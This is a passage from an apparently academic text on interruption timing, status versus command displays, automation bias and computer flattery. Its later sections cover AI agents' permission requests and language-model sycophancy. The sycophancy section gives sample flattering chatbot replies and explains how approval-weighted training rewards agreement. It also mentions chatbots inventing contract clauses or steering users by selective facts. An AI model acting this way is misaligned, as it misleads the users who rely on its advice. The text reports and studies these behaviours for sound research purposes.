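McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment with 36 people, most of them engineering students. They played a video game in which diplomats jump from an overrun embassy and the player moves a team of stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each diplomat has to bounce three times, in three different places, to reach safety. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle covered the game, which kept running underneath, and the player had to match shapes by colour or by form.

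Every player used all four methods. The immediate version showed each puzzle as soon as it arrived. The negotiated version flashed a blank puzzle for 0.15 seconds, then let players show or hide the waiting puzzles by pressing a key. The mediated version held puzzles back while many diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

| Aim | Best method | Worst method |
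|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Solving puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Leaving few puzzles undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Getting few puzzles wrong | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching tasks rarely | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

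McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general method, but that the immediate method is best when small delays in handling the interruption matter. The case against the immediate method is a little weaker than it looks in the table. Players made the most puzzle errors with it, but they also left fewer puzzles undone than with the negotiated or scheduled method. As a share of the puzzles they attempted, their errors were reliably higher than with the scheduled method, but not the other methods.

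The mediated method did not save significantly more diplomats than the immediate one. Its software estimated how busy a player was by counting the diplomats on the screen, which is a crude measure because one diplomat about to land needs more attention than several who have just jumped. Players who chose when to handle interruptions could see where each diplomat was. McFarlane noticed that some of them kept track of the hidden game in their heads and fitted single puzzles between bounces, while others waited for a lull and then cleared the whole queue. A better mediator might have matched these players' results, but McFarlane points out that anyone who delegates interruptions to a mediator must then supervise it.

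With negotiation, each announcement is still a small interruption, and each decision to wait takes some thought. About half the players (17) liked the negotiated method best, but five liked it least. Players tended to save more diplomats with the method they preferred, but their opinions of their own skill at multitasking did not predict how well they did. McFarlane therefore suggests letting people choose a method, which seems a more useful setting than asking them how well they cope with interruptions.

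The experiment treated all 80 puzzles as equally important, and one arrived about every three and a half seconds. Office messages arrive less often and vary widely in urgency, so a system that manages them also has to estimate how important each one is.

### Weighing an interruption against a delay

At Microsoft Research, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed that software should make this estimate with decision theory. Their system first infers what the user is doing. It takes evidence from the calendar, the time of day, nearby deadlines, sound in the office, the program in use and the stream of mouse and keyboard actions. From these it calculates a probability for each of a list of states, such as writing with full concentration, browsing, or chatting to a colleague. The expected cost of an alert is then

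$$\text{ECA} = \sum_j p(F_j \mid E)\,C(F_j)$$

where $F_j$ is a state of attention, $E$ is the evidence and $C(F_j)$ is the cost of the alert to somebody in that state. The cost also depends on the form of the alert. A window that covers the user's work until she closes it costs more than one that appears at the edge of the screen and fades.

The system also estimates how much the user loses for each minute that she doesn't see the message. Horvitz and his co-authors trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an email is urgent from its header and text, and these probabilities give an average rate of loss, $r$. Since people check their email without prompting, an alert saves only the time until the next check. If that is $T$ minutes away, the net value of an alert now is

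$$\text{NEVA} = rT - \text{ECA}$$

and the system should send the alert if the result is positive.

Suppose an email reaches the bookkeeper at 10:00 and she will next check her email at 10:15. The software estimates a 20% chance that the email is urgent, in which case each minute of delay would cost her 8 cents, and an 80% chance that it is routine, in which case each minute would cost her half a cent. The expected loss is therefore 2 cents a minute. The table gives invented costs for interrupting her, with the software's estimates of what she is doing at 10:00 and 10:05.

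| State | Cost of an alert | Probability at 10:00 | Probability at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice | 50 cents | 60% | 10% |
| Reading the news | 10 cents | 30% | 80% |
| Talking to a colleague | 20 cents | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost | | 35 cents | 15 cents |

At 10:00, an alert would cost 35 cents and prevent a 30-cent loss from delay, so the software waits. By 10:05 she has probably finished the invoice. An alert now costs 15 cents and prevents the remaining 20 cents of loss, so the software sends it. Including the 10 cents she lost during the wait, the total cost is 25 cents, compared with 35 cents for alerting her at 10:00 and 30 cents for sending no alert.

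The same rule can interrupt too soon, because it compares an alert now only with no alert at all, and not with an alert a few minutes later. If the bookkeeper would not check her email until 10:20, the delay would cost 40 cents, so the software would interrupt her work on the invoice at 10:00 to save 5 cents. Waiting until 10:05 to alert her would cost only 25 cents in total.

Grouping messages can also make an alert worthwhile. Two emails like the first are worth 60 cents together at 10:00. If showing both raises the cost of the alert from 35 cents to only 45, a combined alert is worthwhile even though neither message would justify one on its own. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values together overstates the value of messages on the same subject, since the second may add little to the first.

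The hardest quantity to estimate is how disruptive an interruption would be. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a later Microsoft system that asks users from time to time during a training period how interruptible they are, and learns to predict their answers. The system therefore has to interrupt people to learn when not to. Their answers also reflect how interruptible they feel, which may differ from how much an interruption harms their work. In the UNRAVEL task, for instance, brief interruptions made people lose their place, and people may not notice when this happens.

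### Waiting, but not for ever

Bounded deferral is a simpler policy that accounts for the chance of a better moment soon. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until she is free or a time limit runs out. Waiting up to five minutes for a message costs the bookkeeper at most 10 cents. If interrupting her costs 50 cents while she is busy and 10 cents once she is free, waiting is worthwhile as long as she has more than a 25% chance of becoming free within the limit. For a collision alert, even a second's delay is so dangerous that the limit should be zero.

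The policy works well only if busy spells are short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees set their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on what they were doing at the computer and whether anyone nearby was talking. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

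Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper limit on how long messages would wait, since a message can arrive partway through a spell. But the average wait can exceed the average spell, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. The spells varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. If messages arrive at random, these figures imply that a message arriving while the user is busy would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is longer than the average spell. That is still under a minute, so the case for the policy holds.

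The meaning of "free" is a bigger uncertainty. After a busy spell of only 43 seconds, some of the free time may be a pause for thought, when an alert could be as unwelcome as during typing.

The same researchers used logs to calculate how bounded deferral would have affected a week of email for two employees. With a four-minute limit, alerts during busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. The logs don't show whether either person would have worked better or felt calmer.

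### Tests with users

Iqbal and Bailey's notification system, *Oasis*, combines a time limit with the breakpoints described earlier. To notify the user, a program sends *Oasis* a request such as "at the next medium breakpoint, or in 300 seconds". *Oasis* then monitors the user's actions for a suitable moment. Iqbal and Bailey argued in 2010 that nobody had yet shown that the timing decisions of earlier decision-theoretic systems made interruptions less disruptive, and they tested their own system on people.

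Software trained to detect breakpoints in the work of six people who were programming or drawing diagrams did poorly on six new users, agreeing with them on only about 40% of breakpoints. After retraining on the combined data to find breakpoints of any size, it detected 59% of those in programming and 52% in diagram editing. A missed breakpoint usually only delays the notification. False alarms, which these percentages don't include, are more harmful because they cause notifications to arrive in the middle of an action.

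Sixteen students then each spent about two hours on an open-ended task, during which 16 notifications arrived. Compared with immediate delivery, waiting for a breakpoint reduced their frustration by 20% and their reaction time by 25%, but delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average. Reaction time starts when a notification appears, so the students didn't necessarily see the information sooner. The 25% reduction would make up for a 90-second delay only if they took at least six minutes to react to an immediate notification.

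The students wanted notifications relevant to their task to arrive at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they were still working on it, because if the notifications came later, they felt they had to go back to it. They were happy for general announcements to wait until they had left the task. The best delay is therefore shorter for a relevant message, even one that isn't urgent.

Far larger tests have taken place on phones. *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) describes a three-week trial in Yahoo! JAPAN's Android app with 687,840 users, about half of whom received notifications timed by the new system. The app looked for breakpoints using the phone's sensor readings and settings, such as whether the phone was moving, whether the screen was on and how loud the ringer was. It delayed notifications by about four minutes on average and cut the time people took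 to respond by 49.7%. In most cases, people clicked no later than they would have without the delay, and some clicked earlier. That is plausible because a notification may go unread for much longer on a phone than on a computer somebody is using.

The system counted a breakpoint as correct if the user clicked the notification within ten seconds. During the trial, it gave increasing weight to the phone changing from lying still to tilting, which happens when somebody picks it up. It may therefore have learned to detect when people were about to look at their phones rather than when they had finished a piece of work. The difference hardly matters for a news app, but it would matter to a nurse who picks up her phone to check a dose, because the notification could interrupt her task.

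A later version attracted more clicks. Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda (2019), in *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones*, tested it on 382,518 users for 28 days and reported increases in click rate of up to 60.7%. Yahoo! JAPAN then enabled it for all of the app's more than 10 million users. Clicks show that people used the notifications, but not whether their other work went better. A system trained on clicks will learn when people are most likely to click, which may be when they are bored or trying to settle down to something else.

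### Offers of help that nobody requested

A message from a colleague has some value even if it arrives at a bad moment, but an unrequested offer of help may have none, so the software also has to estimate whether the user wants help. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip known as Clippy, offered help when it detected that someone was writing a letter. Suppose that the offer takes ten seconds to read, dismiss and recover from, and that the help saves a minute for anyone who wants it. The offer is then worth making only if more than one in six letter writers want help, however accurately the program detects letters.

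Refusals are evidence of how likely a user is to want an offer. A user who has turned down the same offer five times is much less likely to want it than a new user, and an assistant that keeps its original estimate will keep interrupting her. Miller's rule against making the same mistake twice amounts to updating that estimate. The way an offer appears also affects how disruptive it is, since an animated character moves at the edge of the user's vision even when it has nothing to offer.

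The same calculation applies to an AI programming assistant that offers unprompted suggestions. A language model may be much better than an older program at inferring what a programmer is trying to do, but correctly inferring her task doesn't show that she wants help with it. Its suggestions can also take longer to evaluate. Somebody can dismiss a tip about letters at a glance, but a proposed change to a program may take minutes to check, and the programmer has to do much of that checking before she knows whether the suggestion was worth her attention.

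The breakpoint results suggest when such an assistant should speak. Switching from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint in *Oasis*, and the students wanted relevant information at about that point. A comment on the code she has just written could wait until then, while a suggestion about reorganising the whole project could wait until she stops for the day. McFarlane's negotiated method would be more cautious still, with the assistant putting a small mark in the margin and she opening the suggestion when she was ready. If she behaves like the players in his experiment, she'll leave some marks unopened, which is acceptable for a matter of style but not for a security flaw.

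### When an AI agent asks for permission

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, with little supervision. It can interrupt its user to ask for permission before a risky step, or for clarification when the instructions are ambiguous. A request for permission is worth making when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the step is harmful, $L$ is the loss it would cause, $d$ is the chance that the user will notice the problem if asked, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting her. The difficulty is that $d$ depends on how often the agent asks. A request to which the right answer is nearly always yes resembles an alarm that is nearly always false, and people learn to discount such alarms.

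Suppose an agent takes 100 steps a day, two of them harmful. If it asks the user about every step, she may read only one request in ten carefully and catch an average of 0.2 harmful steps a day. If it asks about only the ten steps that look riskiest, she may read eight of the requests carefully. If those ten include an average of 1.5 harmful steps, she'll catch 1.2, six times as many. An average of 0.5 harmful steps a day will fall outside the ten and go ahead without anyone seeing them.

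The benefit depends on how well the agent recognises risk. If it picked its ten steps at random, they would include only 0.2 of the harmful ones, and she would catch 0.16, slightly fewer than when it asked about everything. An agent that can't tell which of its actions are dangerous gains little from asking less often. Its developer would do better to limit what it can do, or to make its actions easy to undo, which lowers $L$.

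The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of whether they read them. If two of 100 requests should be refused, a user who judges every request correctly approves 98%, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A developer could learn more by running a drill that mixes in some requests for actions that are plainly wrong but would do nothing if approved. Comparing the share of these that users approve with the share of sound requests they approve gives the same measure of sensitivity that Pak and colleagues used for chatbot advice. A user who approves 98% of both kinds has a sensitivity of zero, even though her overall approval rate is the same as that of the user who judges every request correctly.

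Clarifying questions are different because the agent needs information that only the user has. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of guessing wrong, multiplied by the burden of redoing the work, exceeds the burden of the interruption. The least disruptive time to ask is usually before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. Half an hour later, she may be absorbed in something else and would have to stop and recall what she wanted.

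Some ambiguities appear only after work has started, so the agent also needs a policy for questions that arise later. It could stop and ask for an immediate answer, save its questions for an agreed time, or leave a question for the user to find while it carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The last option suits a busy user, but McFarlane's players were slow to deal with interruptions they could put off. If all the remaining work depends on the answer, an unobtrusive question may leave the agent idle for hours.

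## Describing the situation versus telling people what to do

After deciding when a system should give a message, designers still have to decide how much of the choice to leave to the user. An aircraft's icing monitor could use a status display, which reports the situation ("ice on the tailplane") and leaves the choice of action to the crew, or a command display, which tells the crew what to do ("reduce flap, pull back").

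The choice matters because ice can cause two kinds of stall, and the remedy for one can make the other worse. If the wing stalls, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. The tailplane normally holds the nose up by pushing the tail down. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps, since extending them often triggers this kind of stall.

Pilots may have little time to work out which stall they face. According to AOPA's *Wx Watch Tailplane Icing*, most tailplane icing incidents occur on the approach to landing, when workload is highest and the flaps are out. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing an experimental "smart icing system", surveyed regional airline pilots. About 93% of the 386 who replied detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit.

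### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages according to which part of a person's thinking or acting the machine takes over.

| Stage | What the machine does | Icing example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Records airspeed, pitch and forces on the controls |
| Information analysis | Combines the data into an assessment | "Ice on the tailplane" |
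| Decision and action selection | Chooses or recommends an action | "Reduce flap, pull back" |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | Moves the controls itself |

Status displays belong to the first two stages and command displays to the third. A machine can also do more or less within a stage. At the third, it might list several options, recommend one, or announce what it will do unless the user objects. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman proposed choosing among such designs mainly by how they affect human performance, including mental workload.

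A command display, as Bragg and colleagues put it, saves the crew the step from diagnosis to action. It also makes the system's errors harder to catch. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" can compare the claim with what she feels, because a stalling tailplane tends to shake the control column, while a stalling wing tends to shake the whole aircraft. If the evidence doesn't fit, she has a reason to doubt the system. If she reads "reduce flap, pull back" instead, she first has to work out what diagnosis led to the command, and by then she may have obeyed it.

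A command also depends on a judgement about how much each possible harm matters. Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 10% chance of a dangerous condition and disagree about operating, because one gives more weight to the risk of needless surgery. A machine's recommendation to operate depends on how those risks are weighted, so it may not suit the patient even if the 10% estimate is perfect.

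### Experiments with wrong advice

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two kinds of aid in a simulated air defence task, in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group received information about an aircraft's identity, another received only a recommendation on whether to engage it, and a third received both. Unreliable aid worsened performance in all three groups, but unreliable recommendations worsened it more than unreliable information did.

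In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 professional pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had a status display from a smart icing system, nine had a command display and nine had neither. They also varied whether the system was accurate, whether the pilots knew the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

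Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they performed worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid.

That condition is stricter than the results require. A display that does badly when it is wrong can still be the better choice if it is wrong rarely enough and helps enough the rest of the time. The experiment shows the direction of this trade-off, but nine pilots per group are too few to estimate its size precisely.

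Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied both the type and the reliability of an automated aid. Eighteen people played a military commander who had seconds to match enemy targets with friendly units. One version of the aid listed the relevant information, while three others ranked or selected the options in different ways. The aid was right 60% or 80% of the time. People made decisions faster with reliable automation than without an aid.

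At 80% reliability, wrong advice lowered accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only supplied information. At 60%, wrong advice lowered accuracy with both types of aid. This is probably because people become suspicious of an aid's recommendations after seeing it fail often, but stop checking them after seeing it succeed. So although a more reliable aid makes fewer errors, users are less likely to catch each one. Guyton later compared the same two types of aid at Clemson, using sorted and unsorted lists.

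### The 2014 meta-analysis

Chance can strongly affect the results of a single experiment of this size, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two "degrees of automation". An aid had a higher degree if it worked at a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating any two that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

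| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

With more automation, routine performance was better, but performance after a failure was worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The workload result is less certain than these two results because, of the 12 experiments that measured it, two found a strong increase and four found no relation.

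The most cited result concerns the boundary between the second and third stages, where an aid stops describing and starts recommending. In six experiments that crossed it, including the three above, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the values listed for the individual experiments imply that the other four didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. The two taus were −0.82 and −1, which average to about −0.9. Both experiments came from the same Berlin group, and Onnasch was an author of both.

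"Breakdown" also has a narrow meaning in these figures, covering only cases in which the aid stops working and people have to do the task by hand. When a pilot obeys a wrong command, the aid is still running and she doesn't know that it is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues counted such errors as signs of poor awareness, and the average relation was weaker for awareness. Their analysis supports caution about commands, but the direct evidence on wrong commands still comes mostly from the small experiments.

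Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, with emergent behaviour that nobody could deduce from laboratory tasks. This objection has some force, because 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), the same pair did not find the trade-off in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the effect, but with three expert studies they could hardly have detected a difference.

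### Why collision avoidance gives orders

TCAS uses both kinds of display. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, it issues a traffic advisory, which shows the crew where the other aircraft is. The crew looks for it and prepares, but does not manoeuvre on this advisory alone. If the threat continues, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which gives an order such as "Climb, climb". According to the FAA's guide to the system, the pilot is expected to start responding within five seconds.

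Those five seconds give a pilot little time to work out a manoeuvre from a traffic display. The pilot may misjudge the other aircraft's height or watch the wrong aircraft. TCAS also measures the other aircraft's direction too coarsely to support a turn, so it orders only vertical manoeuvres.

Even a pilot who knows exactly where both aircraft are could choose the wrong manoeuvre, because the right one depends on what the other crew does. Two sensible crews looking at the same status display could both decide to climb, and they may still collide. Unlike a status display, TCAS II can coordinate the crews. When both aircraft carry it, the two units exchange messages and give complementary orders, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

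On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after only one crew followed its TCAS order. A controller had told a Russian passenger jet to descend, and seconds later its TCAS ordered a climb. The crew kept descending. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed its own TCAS order to descend. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

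Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The unneeded advisories that annoyed crews in the early 1990s usually led to a short climb or descent, while ignoring a correct one could kill hundreds of people. A mistaken order to pull back for tailplane icing is much more dangerous than an unneeded advisory, because if the wing has stalled instead, pulling back deepens the stall.

### When the better display switches

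These cases suggest that a command is better when the aid is very reliable, when the user has too little time to turn a diagnosis into an action, or when following a wrong command does little harm. They also suggest that a status display is better when errors are fairly common, the user has time to check, and a wrong action is hard to undo.

To put numbers on this, let $r$ be the share of cases in which the aid is right. Let $G$ be the extra share of correct actions that a command produces when the aid is right, and $H$ the extra share of wrong actions that it produces when the aid is wrong. Finally, let $k$ be the cost of a mistake when the aid is wrong, divided by the cost of a mistake when it is right. The command is better when

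$$rG > k(1-r)H$$

which means that the better display switches at a reliability of

$$r^* = \frac{kH}{G + kH}$$

Suppose a pilot has half a minute to act. When the aid is right, she acts correctly 92% of the time with a status display and 98% with a command. When the aid is wrong, she acts correctly 60% of the time with the status display and 30% with the command. The command's gain when the aid is right ($G$) is therefore 6 points, and its loss when the aid is wrong ($H$) is 30. If all mistakes are equally bad, the command is better when the aid is right more than 30/36 of the time, or about 83%. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the status display is slightly better (85.6% correct actions against 84.4%). At 90%, the command is better (91.2% against 88.8%).

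The next table changes only the time available. All the figures are invented.

| Time to act | Correct with status display (aid right / wrong) | Correct with command (aid right / wrong) | Command better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several minutes | 97% / 85% | 98% / 50% | 97% reliability |
| Half a minute | 92% / 60% | 98% / 30% | 83% reliability |
| A few seconds | 70% / 35% | 98% / 30% | 15% reliability |

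The status display's main advantage is that it gives the pilot a chance to check the warning, which is hard to do in a few seconds. The relative harm of the possible errors can move the switch point as much as the time available does. If obeying a wrong command does five times as much harm as mishandling a correct warning, the switch point for a pilot with half a minute rises from 83% to 96%. If it does a tenth as much harm, as an unnecessary climb might, the switch point falls to 33%.

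The result of Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman suggests that, in practice, $H$ grows as the aid improves and users stop checking. If the pilot with half a minute catches only 10% of wrong commands from a highly reliable aid, instead of 30%, the switch moves from 83% to 89%. A designer who measured how well people catch errors with a poor prototype would then overestimate how well they will catch them with the finished product.

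The reliability figure may also be too optimistic. The neural network in the smart icing system estimated the severity of icing almost perfectly in simulation. Bragg and colleagues attributed this mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, and warned that the model might be less accurate in practice. The system's reliability in flight might therefore be too low to justify commands that seemed justified in simulation.

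### Where the rule fails

A status display can also mislead people, since a message like "ice on the tailplane" is a conclusion that may be wrong. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied aids that detect conflicts between aircraft. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. Showing the underlying measurements beside the conclusion would help users check it, although reading them takes time.

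Some users cannot act on a diagnosis. An automated external defibrillator analyses a patient's heart rhythm and tells a bystander whether to press the shock button. A trace of the rhythm would mean nothing to most bystanders, so the machine has to give instructions, even though there may be time for a few words of explanation. But inexperience also makes a wrong instruction harder to recognise, as the icing pilots' trouble with unfamiliar conditions suggests. The defibrillator's checks are therefore very strict, and it will not deliver a shock unless it finds a suitable rhythm.

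McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids, even when the advice would help. For such users, $G$ depends on both what the aid displays and whether they follow it. If they obey commands no more often than they act on information, the time saved by a command is worth little.

### Recommendations from AI systems

An AI system can give advice by describing the situation or by telling people what to do. An AI assistant for doctors might write "the white cell count has doubled since Monday, and the X-ray shows a new shadow", or simply "start antibiotics". People can trust AI recommendations too readily, just as they do those of older machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links this tendency to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

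Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI help. People who received a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing from it, even when they had made their own choice first. People who received only the explanation, and had to decide for themselves, learned about nutrition and also made better decisions than they would have without help. For somebody who will face similar decisions again, the learning may matter more than the time a recommendation saves.

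*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off between an AI that recommended investments and one that responded to the user's own reasoning. The AI that responded to users' reasoning fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. Neither study shows how people would cope with a seriously wrong system under time pressure, which was the main question in the cockpit experiments.

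Leaving out the recommendation protects a chatbot user less than it protects a pilot with an icing monitor. The pilot can check the monitor against other instruments and the feel of the control column. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a contract may have no independent evidence, and the chatbot may have invented the clause it describes. It can also steer her without recommending anything, by mentioning only the facts that favour one choice. An information-only answer helps her catch a mistake if she can check the information.

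### Confident and hedged answers

A chatbot can also weaken a recommendation by expressing doubt about it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers used first-person hedges like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Much of the gain seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

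That study tested how hedges affect readers. Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and its user has time to check 25. If it hedges on 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, she can check those 25 and find 15 errors. If it hedges on 25 answers at random, she will find about five. If it hedges on everything, as the models in Zhao and Hawkins's study tended to do even with praise, the hedges don't help her choose which answers to check.

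*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines this match between wording and accuracy. People who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher sensitivity, in the terms used for Pak's quiz).

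The method depends on how well the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. A model that assigns high confidence to a false answer will state it firmly, and careful wording will make the error more convincing.

Users can also find such errors when they have evidence to inspect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Kim and colleagues to their earlier work, reports an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can therefore make a recommendation more persuasive, while a source gives the user something outside the answer to check it against, much as the shaking control column does for the pilot.

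## What praise and flattery from computers do to judgment

Machines can praise their users' work, agree with their opinions or approve of their conduct. People generally enjoy this, and early experiments suggest that they enjoy it even when they know the praise is empty.

### Praise that means nothing

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. They suggested questions that could help the computer guess better in later games, and it commented on their suggestions. The researchers told one group that the computer's praise reflected the quality of their suggestions, and told another, the flattery group, that the praise was unrelated to what they had suggested. A third group received generic feedback.

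Compared with the third group, the flattered players were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Players who thought the praise was sincere responded similarly. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person.

The flattered players' belief that they had done better is not evidence that they had. Each group had only about 14 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over one standard deviation, so the experiment can't show that sincere and empty praise work equally well. It did detect an effect of flattery compared with generic feedback, but a sample this small probably exaggerates the size of that effect.

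In 2004, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles used the same three kinds of feedback with 158 Australian students and compared those with more and less experience of computers. Only the experienced students responded to the computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from other people. They felt better, judged the computer's performance more favourably and tended to believe it was telling the truth. This result counts against Heyselaar's suggestion that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. It fits the habit explanation better, since experienced users can operate a computer without much thought.

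Flattery can also make people less willing to follow a machine's advice. In a 2008 experiment by Eun-Ju Lee, people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. It gave some players only factual feedback and added praise for others. Flattery improved impressions of the computer, but only among women and only when a cartoon character accompanied the text. The flattery also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to adopt its suggestions.

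Lee's result may differ from Fogg and Nass's because the players had different tasks. Fogg and Nass's players only had to say how they felt and how well they thought things had gone, so they lost nothing by accepting empty praise. Lee's players had to decide whether to accept an answer that might be wrong, which gave them a reason to wonder why the computer was praising them.

### Why empty praise might work

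One explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. A player who hears that her suggestion was clever has a motive to believe it, which could explain why flattered players rated their own performance more highly. Self-enhancement doesn't directly explain why they liked the computer more.

Reciprocity could explain that. If praise feels like a favour, people may return it with a good rating. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes another experiment, in which people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and better for it, and there were signs that people retaliated against an unhelpful machine. But help with a task has practical value, which empty praise lacks, so the experiment shows only that people can feel indebted to a computer.

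Both explanations also require people to disregard what the researchers told them about the praise. People may fail to discount a source they know is uninformative, perhaps because they feel pleased before they remember that the praise is random, and remembering doesn't fully remove the feeling. If so, baseless criticism would lower people's opinion of their work, whereas under self-enhancement they would readily dismiss it. A fourth group in the guessing game, given random criticism, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

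In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Lee (2010) used flattery to test whether people respond socially to computers out of mindless habit or because they anthropomorphize them. In one experiment, she varied how human the interface looked, and cartoon characters made people rate the computer more positively overall. That result alone doesn't show that anthropomorphism causes the response to flattery, because people may prefer an interface with a character whether or not it flatters them.

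### Praise, agreement and endorsement

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The term covers several behaviours that studies often mix together. Suppose someone shows a chatbot her business plan for a café. She mentions that she expects a profit within three months and has just left her job without notice.

| Behaviour | A sycophantic reply | What the reply gets wrong |
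|---|---|---|
| Praise | "This is an outstanding plan." | The quality of her work |
| Agreement | "You're right, three months is realistic." | A claim about the world |
| Endorsement | "Leaving like that was the right thing to do." | Whether her conduct was justified |

A chatbot can praise a user's writing, agree with her forecast, or endorse her conduct without doing the other two. It could admire her writing and still reject her forecast, or accept the forecast and tell her that she had treated her employer badly. It can even endorse her conduct by disagreeing with her, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies, "You did what was right for you."

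Researchers can also detect some of these behaviours more easily than others. Figures from other cafés could show that the forecast is unrealistic, but there are no such figures for deciding whether she should have given notice. Researchers who study endorsement usually compare the chatbot with a sample of human advisers, so their results depend partly on which advisers they choose.

### How training on approval can reward sycophancy

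After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The score can combine many signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. If users tend to like agreement, any weight on their approval pushes the model towards agreeing with them.

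How far it moves depends on the weights. As a simplified example, let the score be

$$R = (1-w)Q + wU$$

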